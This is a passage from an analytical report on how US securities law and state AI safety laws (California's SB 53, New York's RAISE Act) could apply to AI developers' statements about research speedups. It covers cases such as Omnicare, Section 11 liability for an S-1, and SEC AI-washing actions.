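No court appears to have applied *Omnicare* to a speedup figure, so these answers are guesses based on the Court's examples. In the third case, the company could largely protect itself by adding that its internal estimates ranged from 1.2 to 2.3. Arnold & Porter (2015) note that courts take "hedges, disclaimers, and apparently conflicting information" into account. Disclosing the range would also give investors a much better idea of the truth.

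In practice, investors have difficulty finding out about the omitted fact. Arnold & Porter add that investors have to identify particular facts about the basis for the opinion, usually before a court will let them see internal documents. Outsiders wouldn't know that the measurement team's study existed unless an employee told them. If a case survives this stage, the company can be forced to disclose a lot of information. Ehsan (2026), in *Oracle to Face Bondholders Who Say It Hid Its OpenAI Risk*, reports that a judge has refused to dismiss a suit against the software company Oracle, and that the next phase could make Oracle reveal a number it has never disclosed.

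### Liability for an S-1

The SEC, the US securities regulator, doesn't vouch for companies' registration statements. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". Investors rely instead on the threat of lawsuits. If an S-1 misstates a material fact, the company is liable even for an honest mistake. Its directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) can defend themselves by showing they investigated with reasonable care.

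Damages could be large. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, so it and its existing shareholders sold about 980 million shares. If the price had fallen to $70 by the time buyers sued over a false statement, they could claim up to $13 a share, or about $12.7 billion. The company could reduce this by showing that part of the fall had other causes, which wouldn't be hard in an autumn when AI shares fell generally.

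Section 11 also excludes some losses and some buyers. Someone who paid $97 on the first day of trading and sold at $85 would recover nothing under it, because damages don't cover any amount paid above the offering price. Buyers must also trace their shares to the registration statement that misled them, and Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026) describes a March ruling that dismissed a claim against Barclays on this ground. Tracing becomes difficult once employees and early investors start selling shares that weren't part of the offering.

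Forecasts usually get more protection than statements of fact. A 1995 law shields a company's forecast if it comes with meaningful warnings, or if investors can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. But the law excludes forecasts made in connection with an initial public offering. The usual explanation is that Congress wanted to protect companies whose forecasts investors could compare with a track record, and newcomers have less of one. The law also covers only companies that already file regular reports with the SEC, according to PolicyRisk. Anthropic therefore had no protection under it before or during its offering, though its later forecasts can qualify. OpenAI still has no protection under the law because it doesn't yet file those reports.

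Courts have developed a similar protection. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) explains that private companies can use it too, if they give sufficient warnings and don't intend to deceive. A hedge like Amodei's "I think, I don't know" at Davos would help.

The law professor Amanda Rose thinks the exclusion does more harm than good. In a letter to the SEC, Rose argued that it suppresses nearly all public disclosure of managers' projections in initial offerings, which harms reasonable investors. Anthropic's declaration that it had met its acceleration threshold fits this argument fairly well, since it contained no figure or date that an investor could later hold against the company. A wish to keep secrets from rivals would explain the omission equally well.

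Warnings can also mislead if they present something that has already happened as only a possibility. In May, an appeals court dismissed a suit against the clothing company Gap, which had warned that it might misjudge demand when it allegedly already had. Cornerstone Research reports that the court distinguished risks found throughout an industry from "more discrete, context-dependent, or event-driven risks". Failing to notice a sudden acceleration sounds much more like the second kind. Anthropic warned in its first S-1 that this might happen, and disclosed a week later that it already had. Since Anthropic corrected the warning before selling any shares in the offering, the earlier wording probably creates little liability.

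### The AI-washing cases

The authorities have brought several cases over false claims about AI:

| Company | Claim | What the authorities found or alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | Its AI used clients' data to predict which companies would succeed | It didn't have the capabilities it claimed | $225,000 penalty (2024) |
| Global Predictions | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false | $175,000 penalty (2024) |
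| Presto Automation | Its AI took drive-through orders without human help | Most orders needed human help, and for a time the technology was another company's | Order to stop, no fine (2025) |
| Nate | Its app used AI to complete online purchases | Workers made the purchases by hand | Criminal and civil fraud charges against its founder (2025) |

Delphia and Global Predictions, both investment advisers, settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, according to the SEC (2024). Delphia had made the claims at issue for four years in official filings, in a press release and on its website. The SEC did not fine Presto, partly because of the company's poor finances. Prosecutors charged Nate's founder, who had raised more than $40 million from investors, with crimes that carry up to 20 years in prison.

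None of the four was a leading AI developer, and none of the cases concerned the speed of AI research. The Presto and Nate cases come closest, because they concerned how much work the AI did without people. A developer would be making a similar misstatement if it reported its agents' successes as unaided when staff had often stepped in. But Presto's claim was simple to test by counting the orders that people had handled. A regulator would find it much harder to prove that a company's estimate of a twofold speedup was false, since even METR, with access to Anthropic's data, wouldn't have been surprised by a speedup of either 1.3 or 3 times.

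### Enforcement and lawsuits in 2026

SEC enforcement actions fell 40% in two years, from 583 in the 2024 fiscal year to 456 in 2025 and 348 in 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). The agency's leaders say they don't judge success by case counts. They have set up an Office of Super Intelligence and Analytics, which WilmerHale expects to spot anomalies earlier and speed up document review.

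However, the SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Reuters that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures. Prentice (2026) reported this in *US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures* on 30 October, four days after Anthropic made its S-1 public. The article mentions worries about an AI bubble and circular deals, but not research speed. EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) notes that Reuters didn't identify any company under review.

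SEC staff said in 2024 that they would consider whether companies had a reasonable basis for claims about AI's prospects, which could include forecasts of faster research. In December 2025 an advisory committee recommended that companies report separately on any material effects of AI on their internal operations. Neither document is a binding rule, according to EconoTimes. If the SEC adopted the committee's recommendation, AI companies might have to disclose a research speedup they would rather keep private.

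Private investors have brought more cases. Cornerstone Research counted 15 AI-related class actions in the first half of 2026, almost as many as the 16 in all of 2025. Seven of the 15 concerned AI development. All 15 alleged fraud under Section 10(b), and only one also made a claim under Section 11.

A few lawsuits come close to this subject. Law360's *Microsoft Heads Accused Of Lying To Investors On AI Strategy* reports that a shareholder accuses Microsoft's leaders of praising the success of its AI products while the company fell behind other developers. The complaint alleges exaggerated progress, but it concerns products and a partnership, not the pace of research. Companies can also be sued for playing down AI's effects. According to Law360's *CVS Must Face Investor Claims Over AI Use Omissions*, investors say the health company CVS concealed how much of its profit came from using AI,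 and a judge let part of the case proceed.

No SEC case or investor lawsuit appears to have concerned a leading developer's acceleration figures. This is weak evidence that the figures are accurate, since Anthropic has been public only since 19 November and OpenAI is still private. Investors would also struggle to prove their losses. In July, an appeals court refused to let investors sue Boeing as a group because they hadn't explained how to calculate the inflation in its share price on any given day. Investors in an AI company would have to separate the effect of an acceleration figure on the share price from the effects of revenue, new models and market sentiment.

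A company could still be liable for misleading claims about a quantity that is hard to measure. In March, a jury found Elon Musk liable for false or misleading statements about the number of fake accounts on Twitter.

### False statements under AI safety law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is meant to protect the public rather than investors. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that it bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a company follows its own safety framework. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve an AI model doing something such as helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

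A speedup figure becomes a statement about these matters when a company uses it to argue that its models are safe, as Anthropic did in its August risk report.

Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. A California Assembly analysis lists the changes, including an exemption for statements made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, similar to the protection for opinions after *Omnicare*. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. In the third quarter, Anthropic took in $1 million of revenue about every eight minutes.

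The law might still make companies say less. A reader of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objected that the safest response to a ban on misleading statements about risk is not to talk about risk. SB 53 partly deals with this by requiring large developers to publish their risk assessments for new models. But assessments of models used only internally, which are the ones that speed up research, go to a state agency that keeps them confidential.

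SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* says they can go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger. The law covers employees whose job involves assessing or managing serious safety incidents, but not contractors. One of these employees could disclose that a risk report hid how fast research was going. SB 53 probably wouldn't protect an engineer who reported a blog post for exaggerating the company's speed, because exaggerating speed doesn't usually hide a danger.

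The engineer could go to the SEC instead. WilmerHale reports that the SEC awarded more than $158 million to 65 whistleblowers in the 2026 financial year, an average of about $2.4 million each. The average award is far more than the $50,000 that the shareholding employee in the earlier example would lose from a correction. But the SEC pays only when the penalties and repayments exceed $1 million, so the Delphia and Global Predictions cases wouldn't have qualified.

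New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, lets the state's attorney general sue large developers for making false statements or failing to file required reports. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, it is a safety law, so it probably doesn't cover claims that matter only to investors.

Legal penalties don't work well as a threat unless somebody can discover that a statement is false. California's legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030, according to the California Legislature. Illinois will require annual audits of large developers from 2028, under what the law firm Morrison Foerster calls the first such state law. If the auditors check whether a company has followed its safety framework, they would need to examine Anthropic's speedup, because the acceleration threshold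 in the company's framework depends on it. They might not examine the speedup at a company whose framework had no such threshold.

### A blog post, a risk report and an S-1

Suppose a company's best internal estimate is that its research goes 1.5 times as fast as a year ago. It might write "three times as fast" to impress investors or "barely faster" to reassure regulators. These are the main rules that could apply:

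| Document | "Three times as fast" | "Barely faster" |
|---|---|---|
| Blog post | Section 10(b), if the company knew better or was reckless | Section 10(b) on the same terms; SB 53 if the post uses the figure to play down catastrophic risk |
| Risk report | Section 10(b), if it deceived investors | SB 53, and New York's law from 2027; Section 10(b) if it deceived investors |
| S-1 | Section 11, even without intent; Section 10(b) if there was intent or recklessness | Section 11, if buyers lose money as a result; SB 53 if it makes catastrophic risk look lower |

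Companies are probably most tempted to exaggerate in blog posts, where the law is also weakest. If a company sincerely believed a flattering staff survey, it didn't intend to deceive anyone, and a court might not find it reckless. Its claim would still be an overstatement as defined here.

In the S-1, "Our research is three times as fast" is a statement of fact, so the company could be liable for an honest error. Adding "we estimate" would make it an opinion, and investors would then have to show that the company didn't believe the estimate or left out something important about its basis.

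Buyers of a company's shares could argue that it hid a material risk by understating the speedup in its S-1, even though the company was improving faster than they were told. For example, the true figure might come out, Congress might restrict the company's research, and the share price might fall below the offering price.

Most cases about the risk report would probably depend on whether the good-faith exemption applies. A company that had estimated a factor of 1.5 would struggle to defend "barely faster." Anthropic could defend "not yet by a factor of 2" much more easily, because it matched the company's central estimate.
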